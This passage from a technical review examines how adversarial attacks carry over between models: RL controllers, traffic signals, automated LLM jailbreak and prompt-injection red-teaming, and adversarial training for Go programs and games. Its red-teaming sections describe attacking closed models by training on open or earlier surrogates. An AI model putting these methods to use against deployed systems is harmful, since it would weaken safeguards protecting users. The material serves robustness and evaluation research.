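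This ratio can mislead, because two attacks can perform equally when both are weak. Attacks built from the victim's own recordings beat random noise in only 19 of the 33 comparisons, while those built from another controller's recordings did so in 25. On one driving task, the victims' own recordings contained so few violations that the danger score failed completely, while borrowed recordings worked in both directions. For another pair, on a flying task, the transfer failed in one direction. The results suggest that the attacker learned something about the task rather than the habits of one controller. They don't show whether attacks transfer to a different task or to a robot with different dynamics, since Fan and colleagues tested neither.

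A further test used a small physical robot on an indoor track. The attacker changed the processed camera image inside the control system, not the scene in front of the camera. Using only its surrogate's gradients, the attacker drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs. The robot never left the track in five runs with random changes of the same size, or in 20 runs without an attack.

How much a surrogate weakened the attack depended on the attack's aim. Fan and colleagues measured the share of each run that the robot spent breaking its limits or off the track. For the attack on the danger score, replacing the victim's gradients with the surrogate's reduced this share from 82% to 65%, a difference that chance could explain. For an attack that tried to change the chosen action as much as possible, the share fell from 84% to 35%. Each attack had only five runs with the victim's gradients,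 but the second drop is large. Leaving the track is bad for any controller, but the action that differs most from the surrogate's choice need not harm the victim.

*ARB4WM* (2026) tested agents that learn an internal model of their world and plan with it. On a simple arm-reaching task, observation attacks carried over less well when they targeted the consistency of the agent's internal model than when they targeted its estimate of future reward or made its choice of action more uncertain. On the benchmark's damage scale of 0 to 1, attacks computed on one variant averaged about 0.76 against the other agents, compared with 0.55 for attacks computed on the standard version. The scale compares an agent's score with the maximum possible, not with its own score before the attack, so it counts any earlier shortfall as damage.

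### How accurate the surrogate has to be

Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, varied the surrogate's accuracy. Their victim controls the lights at a simulated junction in Cologne, using reports of the queues on each road. The attacker can observe only its own road and can only add imaginary vehicles to that road's reports. It trained a surrogate to predict which lights the controller would turn green. A surrogate given reports from one road was right 79% of the time, compared with 99% for one given all the reports.

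The table gives the average waiting time in seconds for two limits on the number of imaginary vehicles. Without an attack, the average wait was 5.3 seconds.

| Attacker | Up to 10 vehicles per lane | Up to 20 vehicles per lane |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate with 79% accuracy | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Surrogate with 99% accuracy | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| No surrogate, always adds the maximum | 17.5 | 28.4 |
| No surrogate, adds a random number | 9.8 | 16.2 |

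The two surrogates did similar damage, although a statistical test could not establish that they were equivalent to within two seconds. Accuracy mattered little because the attacker could only exaggerate its queue, so it knew the right direction before any training. A simple rule (third row) did at least as much harm. In a separate comparison with the ten-vehicle limit, access to the controller's own gradients produced a wait of 17.0 seconds, only slightly longer than the surrogate's 16.4.

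The surrogate let the attacker choose between delaying everyone and helping its own road, and it attacked at only 77% of steps. But this experiment cannot show that 79% accuracy is enough when the attacker doesn't already know whether to raise or lower the reports. An attacker that had the controller's gradients and could alter every report in either direction raised the wait to 56.4 seconds. Saleh and colleagues did not test a surrogate-based attacker with the same freedom, for which the surrogate's accuracy would have mattered. The results also come from one junction and mostly from one trained controller.

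Fan and colleagues also degraded their surrogates, by adding noise or random behaviour to the recordings. This increased the errors of the surrogate policy and the prediction model by up to a hundred times. On one driving task, the attack still caused between 0.71 and 1.25 times as much damage as before. On one flying task, the damage usually fell, to as little as 0.15 times the original, and on another it sometimes rose, by up to 25 times. How accurately a surrogate copies the victim evidently does not predict the damage well, at least for an attack designed to cause danger in general.

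Andam and colleagues tested attacks that use no surrogate, a control that most studies with surrogates lack. Their victims are teams of cooperating agents, including simulated warehouse robots. One attack learns to predict each agent's observations from its teammates' and then alters the observations so that the agents' views disagree. The other uses no information about the observations and adds a fixed pattern of increases and decreases to them, chosen to push each agent in a direction unrelated to the others. In six of ten food-gathering tasks, at least one of these attacks matched or beat an attack through a surrogate trained to imitate the victims, and in five of six warehouse tasks they came close. The surrogate had learned from only 5,000 steps of play, so a better one might have given the surrogate attack a larger advantage.

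Without such a control, a successful attack through a surrogate is little evidence about the surrogate itself. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used imitation surrogates to choose one agent in a team at each step and alter its observations. In four of the eight tasks, this attack reduced the team's win rate from 100% to zero. Random changes to every agent's observations also reduced the win rate to zero in three of those four tasks, though these changes were more than twice as large. The paper does not report how often the surrogates chose the same actions as the victims, so its results cannot show how faithful the surrogates had to be for the attack to work.

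## Transfer between language models

In red teaming, developers look for ways to make their language models give harmful replies before other people find them. They now automate much of this work. A testing policy, usually a language model, writes test inputs. The model under test replies, and a grader, usually a third model, classifies each reply as harmful or not. The testing policy learns from these labels by reinforcement learning, while the weights of the model under test stay fixed. The testing policy is the attacker, and the model under test is the victim.

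*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) measures zero-shot transfer in a typical way. It trains a policy on replies from the open model Qwen3-8B, then tests it against both Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, with an untrained model as the baseline. Studies usually report a success rate, which some define as the share of single tries that succeed and others as the share of harmful requests for which at least one of several tries succeeds.

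### From Llama to Mistral and back

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, trained a small network to choose which tests to run. The network learned from 10,000 trials against either Llama-3-70B or Mistral-7B, then ran for 5,000 trials against the other model without retraining. They used two settings, one that explores widely and one that concentrates on what has worked. The table gives the share of trials that succeeded, and its last two columns give two measures of how much success carried over.

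| Source → victim | Setting | Random choice of tests | Transferred policy | Policy trained on the victim | Success retained | Share of learned gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Mistral | Exploring | 25.2% | 31.2% | 36.3% | 86% | 54% |
| Llama → Mistral | Concentrating | 25.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% | 98% | 96% |
| Mistral → Llama | Exploring | 8.8% | 18.4% | 15.5% | 119% | 143% |
| Mistral → Llama | Concentrating | 8.8% | 25.4% | 45.0% | 56% | 46% |

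Zymet and colleagues report the "success retained" figures, which divide the transferred policy's success rate by that of a policy trained on the victim with the same setting. These figures include successes that require no learning. On Mistral, choosing tests at random would "retain" 69% of the exploring policy's success. The last column subtracts the random rate from both policies' success rates before dividing, which lowers the 86% to 54%.

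The rates for policies trained on the victim include their early trials, when the network had learned almost nothing, while the transferred policies started fully trained. This difference favors every transferred policy in the table, so the 119% does not show that Mistral is a better training victim for Llama than Llama itself. A fairer test would also freeze the policy trained on the victim and run both for the same number of trials. The two concentrating rows differ in more than direction, because the policies trained on Llama used a more extreme version of that setting.

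Zymet and colleagues suggest that training on an easy victim can uncover weaknesses in a harder one. With the concentrating setting, the policy trained on Mistral succeeded 2.9 times as often as random choice on Llama, while the policy trained on Llama succeeded 2.2 times as often on Mistral. But a large multiple is easier to reach when random choice has a low success rate, and the gain in percentage points was smaller on Llama (17) than on Mistral (30).

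### Better-defended models and mixed training

In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained policies against three open models, and one more against two of them together. The table gives success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with one attempt per request. An attempt is a conversation of up to five turns.

| Policy trained on | Against Qwen2.5-7B | Against gpt-oss-20b | Against Llama-3.1-8B |
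|---|---|---|---|
| No victim (untrained) | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | 43% | 45% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 85% | 82% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 50% | 80% |
| gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B | 91% | 84% | 84% |

He and colleagues conclude that better-defended models make better training victims. Across three sets of requests, the policy trained on Qwen averaged 42% success against the two models it had not seen, while those trained on gpt-oss and Llama averaged 72% and 69%. These averages exaggerate the gap because Qwen is the easiest victim, and only the other two policies had it among their unseen models. Against the same unseen victim, the policy trained on the better-defended model still did better on every set of requests, but by 6 to 22 points instead of about 30.

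It is less certain that mixed training helps against an unseen family. The mixed policy averaged 90% against Qwen, and the policies trained on gpt-oss or Llama alone averaged 87%. This three-point gap is about the size of the statistical uncertainty. There was little room to improve, since a policy trained on Qwen itself averaged 91%. Qwen was also not a fully unseen family, because every policy in the study started from a smaller Qwen model.

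He and colleagues also changed the mixed policy's reward, leaving out a term that penalises the policy whenever the victim refuses. In a separate test, adding this term raised a Qwen-trained policy's success against Qwen from 88.5% to 92.1%, but lowered its success against gpt-oss from 66% to 41%. The Qwen-trained policy in the table evidently had the term, since its results match those of the version that did. Dropping the term would have helped that policy against gpt-oss more than switching the training victim to Llama. As with the Go attackers, fitting the attack more closely to the training victim made it less effective against others.

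*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) similarly attributes the strong transfer of an earlier policy, Jailbreak-R1, to its training on diverse victims, but the policies it compares also differ in other ways.

### Families and similar models

Models from one developer often share training data and safety methods, so they may share weaknesses. He and colleagues' Qwen-trained policy succeeded on 64% to 71% of requests against three larger Qwen models, well above its results against gpt-oss and Llama. But they didn't report how an untrained policy does against the larger Qwen models, so these models may just be easier to attack. Their results against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro are also evidence against shared weaknesses as the explanation. A policy trained on Google's open model Gemma succeeded on about 70% of requests, while the mixed policy, which had never trained on a Google model, reached 78%.

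Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured similarity directly, using fixed test prompts instead of a learned policy. They compared how 20 open models represent harmless text internally. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but attacks also transferred well between some dissimilar pairs. When they trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, the two became more alike and attacks carried over better. Similarity therefore seems to be a cause of transfer, though not the only one.

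Transfer may also depend on how similar the models are in robustness. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, trained policies on ordinary models and on models with added defences, then tested them on other victims with requests not used in training. Transfer was strongest between models of similar robustness. Policies trained on weak models did badly against strong ones, and policies trained on strong models lost some of their success against weak ones. In contrast, He and colleagues saw no loss from strong models to weak ones, as their policies trained on gpt-oss and Llama did about as well against Qwen as one trained on Qwen. Their three models may have been too close in robustness for the loss to appear.

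### Tries and graders

Limbach and colleagues allowed 512 tries per request in these tests, and a high success rate over that many tries can hide poor transfer. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose p is 5% against the training victim and 1% against a new one. The policy's success rate per try falls by four fifths, but its success rate over 512 tries falls only from almost 100% to 99.4%.

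An attack should be compared with a no-attack baseline that gets the same number of tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent a set of supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack. They tried each request 50 times, and 83% succeeded at least once. An earlier study that tried the same requests once, with a different grader, had reported 31%.

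Grader errors can also create or hide a difference between two victims. Let r be the true success rate, T the share of real successes that the grader recognises and F the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then, on average,

T × r + F × (1 − r).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two victims, both with a true attack success rate of 50%, and a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the grader misses more successes on the first victim and raises more false alarms on the second. Comparing victims therefore requires measuring both of the grader's error rates on each one, not just its overall accuracy.

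Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 replies that one automated grader had flagged as harmful. The human labellers agreed with the grader in only about 22% of cases. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other graders did little better than chance, and their accuracy depended on the victim. The HarmBench classifier, which He and colleagues used for both training and evaluation, had an accuracy as low as 45% on Llama's replies to plain requests and as high as 58% on those of a Gemma model. One grader had already flagged all of these replies as harmful, so accuracy on unfiltered replies would probably be higher.

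He and colleagues repeated some of their tests with other graders. Averaged over the three open victims, the mixed policy scored 87% under the HarmBench classifier, compared with 85% for the policies trained on each victim. When GPT-4o was the grader, the mixed policy scored lower, at 78% compared with 81%.

A policy trained on a grader's verdicts can also learn to trigger the grader's mistakes. If the grader makes those mistakes whichever victim is replying, the policy will appear to transfer even when the victims share no weakness. In Limbach and colleagues' human check, the largest correction lowered a measured success rate from 36.7% to 11.7%.

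### Testing a closed model through an open one

Testers may have no choice but to train on an open model. OpenAI suspended Limbach and colleagues' account during early experiments, although they had a research grant for red teaming. They turned to GLM-5.3-Flash, which its developer serves through an interface with an undisclosed content filter. With 128 tries per request, the measured success rates were:

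| Policy | Success against GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.5% |
| Jailbreak-R1, trained on other models | 22.5% |
| Trained on the open model Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5% |
| Trained on GLM-5.3-Flash itself | 85.0% |

This comparison has the controls that a transfer test needs. The untrained policy shows how often attacks succeed without training, and the policy trained on GLM shows what direct access adds. The transferred policy's 92.5% success rate is clearly due to training, but its lead over the GLM-trained policy may be chance. If the test used the 40 requests set aside for evaluation, the difference is three requests. The human check covered the GLM-trained policy, whose success rate stayed high after correction, but not the transferred policy.

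Limbach and colleagues suggest that Qwen was the better teacher because it failed more often early in training, giving the policy more successes to learn from. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, found an extreme case of this problem. Their tests measure whether an AI agent follows instructions that an outsider has planted in material it reads. The policy learns from small groups of tries, and a group is useful only if some tries succeed and others fail. If each try succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group of K is useful is

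1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

With a success rate of s = 0.1% and groups of eight attempts, the policy learns from fewer than one group in a hundred. When Yin and colleagues trained a policy directly against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, it never succeeded. When they trained it against two easier OpenAI models first, it succeeded on 45% of test cases within ten tries. Almost any transferred policy would have looked better than the failed one, so a policy trained directly on the victim is an informative control only if its training worked.

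Yin and colleagues then tested the Terra-trained policy on six models it had never trained against. Its success rate within ten tries ranged from 22% against Gemini-3.6-flash to 95% against DeepSeek-v4-flash. The untrained policy scored 0.2% against one of the six and zero against the rest. The training clearly carried over, but the 95% is more than twice the policy's success rate against Terra itself, which suggests that DeepSeek's model is a much easier victim. The untrained policy failed too often to show this difference.

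For someone testing a closed model, a high transferred rate shows a weakness if people confirm that the replies are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists without measuring a rate. A low rate leaves open whether the model has a weakness, as does any failed attack from a surrogate. The Terra-trained policy succeeded on 35.5% of cases against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2 and on 82.3% after further training on that model, so the transferred rate was less than half of what a trained policy could achieve.

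A transferred attack can also do no better than a control. *Red-TTT* (2026) took prompts that a policy had produced for Llama-3-8B and replayed them against gpt-oss-20b. They succeeded on 7.5% of requests, the same rate as prompts from a control that had the same number of tries but did not adapt to Llama.

An earlier version of the closed model can be a far better surrogate than a different model. Meta reported that Muse-Spark-1.3 resists planted instructions better than its predecessor, Muse-Spark-1.2. The Terra-trained policy succeeded on 22.0% of cases against Muse-Spark-1.3, while the policy also trained on Muse-Spark-1.2 succeeded on 73.9% without any training on Muse-Spark-1.3.

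## Defenders trained against attackers they will not meet

Once testers have found an attack, developers can train the victim to resist it. The attacker used in training stands in for later attackers, and it can mislead developers as badly as a surrogate victim can mislead an attacker. For example, the simulated runner from the first section learned to resist one attacker and then lost to new ones.

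### Training in turns

In adversarial training, a defender practises against an attacker that is also learning. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version for simulated robots. Their attacker pushes on chosen parts of the robot, such as its feet, and gains whatever reward the robot loses. Training alternates between two phases:

1. The attacker's policy stays fixed while the defender trains against it.
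2. The defender's policy stays fixed while the attacker trains against it.

Because one player is always fixed, each phase is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Other versions update both players at the same time.

Pinto and colleagues let the attacker keep learning because a defender can overfit to a fixed one. They also limited the attacker's strength, since very large forces make training unstable and a robot that is always stopped has nothing to learn from. After training, they froze the robots and trained new attackers against them. Adversarially trained robots scored higher under these attacks than ordinarily trained robots, and they coped better with changes in mass and friction.

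Taking turns does not always produce a robust policy. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose each player switches to a best response to the other's last move. The defender plays rock, the attacker switches to paper, the defender switches to scissors, the attacker switches to rock, and so on forever. The defender learns to beat the current attacker in every phase, but each policy it learns plays only one move, so its exploitability stays at 1, the highest possible.

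The robot described earlier, which learns to lean into a north wind, has the same problem. If the attacker switches to a south wind, the robot can learn to lean south, but then a north wind will topple it.

Adding randomness to the attacker's actions doesn't solve this. A wind that changes direction at random from moment to moment mostly cancels out over a walk, so the robot never learns that a steady wind could come from either side. It needs some walks with a steady north wind and others with a steady south wind, which separate attackers can provide.

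### Swapping attackers between training runs

Vinitsky and colleagues trained each defender alongside several attackers and picked one at random for each episode. If the defender adapts too closely to one attacker, another can exploit this by pushing in a different direction. The attackers started from different randomly initialized networks, and nothing else in the training forced them to differ.

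To check for overfitting, the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds and tested each defender against attackers from the other runs. Defenders trained with one attacker scored well against their own attacker but very badly against attackers from any other run. Defenders trained with three attackers mostly kept their scores.

The second result is weaker evidence than the first. Each pairing had only 20 trials, and the three-attacker scores are averages over all three attackers from a run, which could hide one that does serious damage. Attackers that share a defender also get less training each, so they may be weaker, as Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge. Every swapped attacker had trained against a different defender, so its failure shows only that one attack did not carry over. Training a new attacker against the frozen defender would be a harder test.

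Better evidence comes from tests with no attacker. The researchers changed the friction of different parts of the robots' bodies in eight ways the defenders had not trained on. The table gives the average reward over these tests and ten training runs. In the last column, the robots trained with random friction and mass instead of attackers.

| Robot | No attacker | One attacker | Three attackers | Five attackers | Random friction and mass |
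|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against three attackers instead of one helped a lot for Hopper and somewhat for HalfCheetah, but made almost no difference for Ant. Since the attackers cannot imitate large changes in friction, the gains suggest that the defenders learned something more general than how to resist particular pushes. Training with random friction and mass worked best on two robots and worst on HalfCheetah, where the policy learned to do well at low friction but not across the rest of the range.

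On another set of tests, which varied mass and friction together, Hopper earned 7% less reward when trained with one attacker than with none. Pinto and colleagues had found that a single attacker helped. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the attackers in that earlier work were more useful because Pinto and colleagues had chosen by hand where the attackers could push.

Adding more attackers eventually stops helping. With total training held constant, Hopper's robustness increased with the number of attackers up to three, then generally declined. Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theory of why using several attackers helps.

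### Joint policy correlation

Three years earlier, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, had turned a similar swap into a numerical measure. They trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random seed, then let every first player play with every second player. This gives a transfer matrix. If D is the average score on its diagonal, where the players trained together, and O is the average everywhere else, the proportional loss is

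(D − O) / D.

The researchers call the underlying effect joint policy correlation: each player's policy has come to depend on the habits of its training partner.

One of their games is laser tag on a grid. A player who hits the other twice with a light beam scores a point and sends the other back to a starting place. The player who is hit loses no points, so both scores can rise together, and the matrix records their sum. On a small map where players could see almost everything, pairs that had trained together scored 30.44 and mixed pairs scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On a larger map where players saw less of the game, the score fell from 20.15 to 5.71, a loss of 71.7%. These losses occurred even though all the players came from the same training procedure and differed only in random seed.

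In two other games on the same kind of grid, the loss almost disappeared, at 0.3% when the players gathered apples and 2.2% when each had to reach a destination. Lanctot and colleagues think the loss was small because the players do not need to coordinate in these games.

A low loss does not imply low exploitability, because the measure only tests a policy with an opponent it did not train with, and an attacker trained against that policy could do far more damage. In a zero-sum game the two players' scores sum to zero, so the matrix has to record one player's score, as in the swap test.

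### Policy-space response oracles

To reduce the dependence on one partner, Lanctot and colleagues train each new policy against a mixture of earlier opponents. Their algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), works as follows:

1. Each player starts with a single policy that acts at random.
2. The players' policies play each other, and a table records the average scores.
3. From this table, the algorithm works out how often each player should use each of its policies.
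4. Each player trains a new policy against the other player's mixture, with one opponent drawn from the mixture for each game.
5. The new policies join the collection, and the process returns to step 2.

Step 3 can use any rule for choosing the mixture. If the rule puts all the weight on the newest opponent, PSRO becomes the alternating best responses that cycled forever in rock-paper-scissors. If it gives every earlier opponent equal weight, PSRO becomes fictitious play, an algorithm from 1951. If it uses a Nash equilibrium of the table, PSRO becomes the double oracle algorithm. In a finite two-player zero-sum game with exact best responses, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium of the full game.

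In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with only rock. The best response is paper, so the algorithm adds paper to the collection. With rock and paper available, the equilibrium is to play paper, so the next best response is scissors. Once the collection has all three moves, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can beat it. The algorithm had to find every move in the game before it could stop, which would be impractical in a game with a vast number of strategies that all matter. However, Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that equilibria in many larger games need only a small share of the strategies.

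An equilibrium mixture can also leave out opponents that a defender should still prepare for. The researchers therefore gave every earlier policy at least a small probability of appearing in training.

A faster approximation of PSRO, tested in laser tag, fixes the number of policies in advance and trains them all in parallel, each against slightly outdated copies of the others. With ten levels of policies, the loss fell from 34.2% to 5.5% on the small map and from 71.7% to 15.0% on the larger one. On the larger map, pairs that had trained together scored slightly less than before (18.72 instead of 20.15), but mixed pairs scored much more (15.90 instead of 5.71). Most of the benefit on that map came from the first few levels, since three levels cut the loss to 24.6% and five to 15.6%.

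In Leduc poker, PSRO and its approximation won more from weak opponents than a method based on fictitious play did, but they ended up more exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that the policies from PSRO and its approximation had learned to recognise an opponent's flaws during a game, and in exchange lost some precision in equilibrium play. A defender trained against a wide range of opponents can therefore still be some way from the safest policy.

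The method also takes a lot of compute, because every new policy needs its own training run and the table grows with every addition. Researchers were still working on this problem in 2026, for example in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* and *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. Tseng and colleagues propose PSRO as a possible defence for Go programs, where a single attacker can take thousands of GPU-days to train.

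### KataGo's training on ring positions

KataGo's developers used a defence that needed fewer resources. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the ring attack. As online players found other versions of the attack, the developers added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent. KataGo plays both sides of these games, so the defence needs no separate attacker, but people must know which positions to include.

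The original cyclic attacker never beat the defended version. But when Tseng and colleagues retrained the attacker against it, using 8% as much compute as the defence, the attacker's win rate rose to 92%.

The developers and the researchers went through this sequence more than once. By December 2023, KataGo had trained on ring positions for a year, but it was still vulnerable to a retrained ring attacker and to the gift attack. In February 2024, the developers added positions from both attacks to the training data. Against the May 2024 network, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 test games.

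Tseng and colleagues then trained an older ring attacker against the May 2024 network for another 293 GPU-days. KataGo's own training between the December and May networks had used about 8,000 GPU-days. The attacker won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, and was still improving when the researchers stopped. Its rings were larger and more elongated than the original ones, but a person could defend against them in the same way, by capturing the attacker's group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring.

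The defence seemed to narrow the attackers' options. The attacker trained against the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, which suggests that other shapes no longer worked as reliably. None of the retrained attackers reached the 97% that the original achieved against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits.

The latest network in these tests is from May 2024. KataGo's developers began releasing stronger networks with a larger design that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack those. Their results therefore do not show whether KataGo is still vulnerable in 2026. Because two rounds of added positions failed, there is reason to test it against new attackers before assuming that it is no longer vulnerable.

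### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions cover only attacks that somebody has already noticed. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process by alternately training KataGo and the attacker for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. Once the defender's win rate stopped rising, they froze it and trained the attacker to beat it.

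Defending took far less compute than attacking. In the third round, the defender needed 10 GPU-days to learn to beat the previous attacker, and the attacker needed 273 to respond. Over all nine rounds, the attackers used 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the defenders' 282. The compute needed to find new attacks therefore limited how many the defender could learn from.

The final defender beat every attacker it had trained against, although it still lost a few per cent of games to some. It also became weaker at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo won 66% of games against it.

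Tseng and colleagues then trained a fresh attacker that had never played the defenders from earlier rounds. It started from an early version of the cyclic attacker that did not yet use rings and could beat the original KataGo only without search. It still learned a ring attack, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits after using less than 5% of the compute that had gone into the final defender. Repeating all of a victim's training should produce an opponent that wins about half its games, so an attack that needs only a small fraction of that compute exposes a serious weakness.

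This attacker leaves many of its own stones one move from capture while the defender builds a long ring around them. Parts of the ring are connected by bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. These joints are normally safe because if the opponent plays in the gap, the defender can connect another way. At the end, the attacker threatens to split one of the joints. The defender connects it, which fills the ring's last free point, and the attacker captures the whole ring. A person could save the ring by capturing any of several loose stones instead.

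At 4,096 visits, the same attacker won only 4% of games, and further training had stopped helping. The attacker from the ninth round, which the defender never trained against, won 59% at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The defender therefore had a serious weakness at 4,096 visits that the fresh attacker had failed to find, so the 4% win rate does not show that the defender is safe when it searches more deeply.

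Both attackers had trained against victims using at most 512 visits, so the difference does not come from practice against deeper search. The ninth-round attacker had used about five times as much compute, and it had developed from an attacker that already worked against deep search. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the starting point and the order of opponents matter a lot. Training can also stall and then suddenly succeed, as it did for the original cyclic attacker after several hundred GPU-days of little progress. A plateau is therefore weak evidence that no better attack exists.

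All nine attackers captured rings, but they differed in where they built the ring and what they put inside it. Some used a large inner group and others a very small one, and two relied on repeated captures at a single point. A human player would see these as versions of one trick, but the defenders appear to have learned them largely separately, so each new version worked until they had trained on it.

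### Why attacks carry over backwards

Tseng and colleagues played every attacker from the nine rounds against every defender. Attackers usually beat defenders from earlier rounds but usually lost to defenders from later rounds that had at least 16 visits. Attacks therefore carried over much better to older victims than to newer ones.

Attacks fail against later defenders mostly because of how the defenders are trained. Each defender trains until it can beat the latest attacker, and its training data still includes games against all the earlier ones. The attackers' games from one round, by contrast, drop out of the training data during the next, so a late attacker can beat old defenders even though it is no longer practising against them.

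A likely explanation is that each defence removes some weaknesses and leaves the rest. Suppose the original program has weaknesses A, B and C, the first defence removes A, and the second also removes B. An attacker trained against the original may learn to use A, which fails against both defended versions. An attacker trained against the second defended version has to use C, which also works against both earlier versions.

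For example, at 65,536 visits, the attacker trained against KataGo's May 2024 main network won 35% of games against the December 2023 main network. The attacker trained against the December network won only 27%, although it had used more compute. The May attacker may have found a better attack because it had to get past a newer defence, but the difference could also come from luck in training.

The pattern has exceptions because a defence can also change how the victim plays. For example, the gift attack did not carry over to the original KataGo, apparently because it could not steer older networks into the positions they misjudged.

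Backward transfer also helps interpret each round's results. In rounds five, six and eight, the new attackers did badly even against the defenders they had trained on, but the ninth-round attacker beat all of those defenders, including at 4,096 visits. The earlier attackers had probably got stuck in training. A developer who had stopped after round eight and trusted the attacker's low score would have overestimated the defence.

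### Timescale separation

The Go experiments give no guarantee that more rounds would ever be enough. Liu and colleagues prove that adversarial training does converge, under certain conditions, if the attacker learns much faster than the defender. They call this timescale separation. In its simplest form, training repeats two steps:

1. Find the attacker's best response to the current defender.
2. Move the defender's action probabilities slightly in the direction that raises its score against that attacker.

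At the end, the algorithm picks one of the defenders produced along the way at random.

The small step prevents the endless cycle in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the defender starts by playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Every update shifts a tenth of the probability from the move that loses to the attacker's move to the one that beats it.

| Update | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Attacker's best response | Exploitability |
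|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Paper | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Rock | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Paper | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Scissors | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Rock | 0.10 |

From here the last three results repeat, with an average exploitability of 0.10. Smaller steps keep the defender closer to playing each action a third of the time, but take more updates. When both players switch fully to best responses, exploitability stays at 1. Liu and colleagues tried four methods without timescale separation on this game, and none reached low exploitability, while their own method came close to zero.

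Finding a best response before every small update takes too much compute in larger games. In a second version of the algorithm, both players take gradient steps, but the attacker's are much larger, so the attacker stays close to a best response. For a permitted error of δ, the proof uses steps proportional to δ⁴ for the attacker and δ⁸ for the defender. With δ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the attacker's steps are 10,000 times as large as the defender's.

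The theorem covers both versions. Exploitability here means a defender's loss to the most damaging attacker within a chosen budget, which is the probability that the attacker controls the opposing agent at each step. A budget of 1 gives the attacker full control. After enough updates, the average exploitability of all the defenders produced during training is at most δ above the lowest achievable value. An individual defender can exceed that bound, but because none can be below the lowest achievable value, at most a tenth of them can be more than 10δ above it.

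The proof makes three main assumptions:

- Each player stores a separate probability for every action in every state.
- Training uses exact gradients, although Liu and colleagues say that the result extends to estimates from sampled games.
- A quantity called the mismatch coefficient is finite. It compares how often play visits each state with how often games start there.

The last condition is restrictive. Every ordinary game of Go starts from an empty board, so no later position can be the starting one. This makes the coefficient infinite, and the theorem gives no guarantee. Starting training games from many different positions could make the coefficient finite, but the guarantee would then apply to the average over those starting positions.

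### Tests in poker and simulated sumo

Liu and colleagues first tested the method in Kuhn poker, a three-card game small enough for a computer to find exact best responses. Training with exact best responses gave the fastest convergence and the lowest exploitability. When both players took gradient steps, a large enough difference in step size did nearly as well, and equal step sizes did worse. These results are encouraging because exploitability can be computed exactly in Kuhn poker. They also go beyond the theorem, since the players used small neural networks and could not see each other's cards.

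In Robosumo, a simulated contest between multi-legged robots, nobody can compute an exact best response, so the researchers froze each finished defender and trained a new attacker against it for 20 million timesteps. The attackers scored lower against defenders trained with timescale separation than against those trained with self-play, fictitious play or adversarial training with equal step sizes.

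They also tested defenders against attackers with more or less control than in training. The table gives the attacker's score, so lower is better for the defender.

| Attacker's control in the defender's training | Tested at 30% control | Tested at 70% control | Tested at full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 70% | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Full | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| No adversarial training | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

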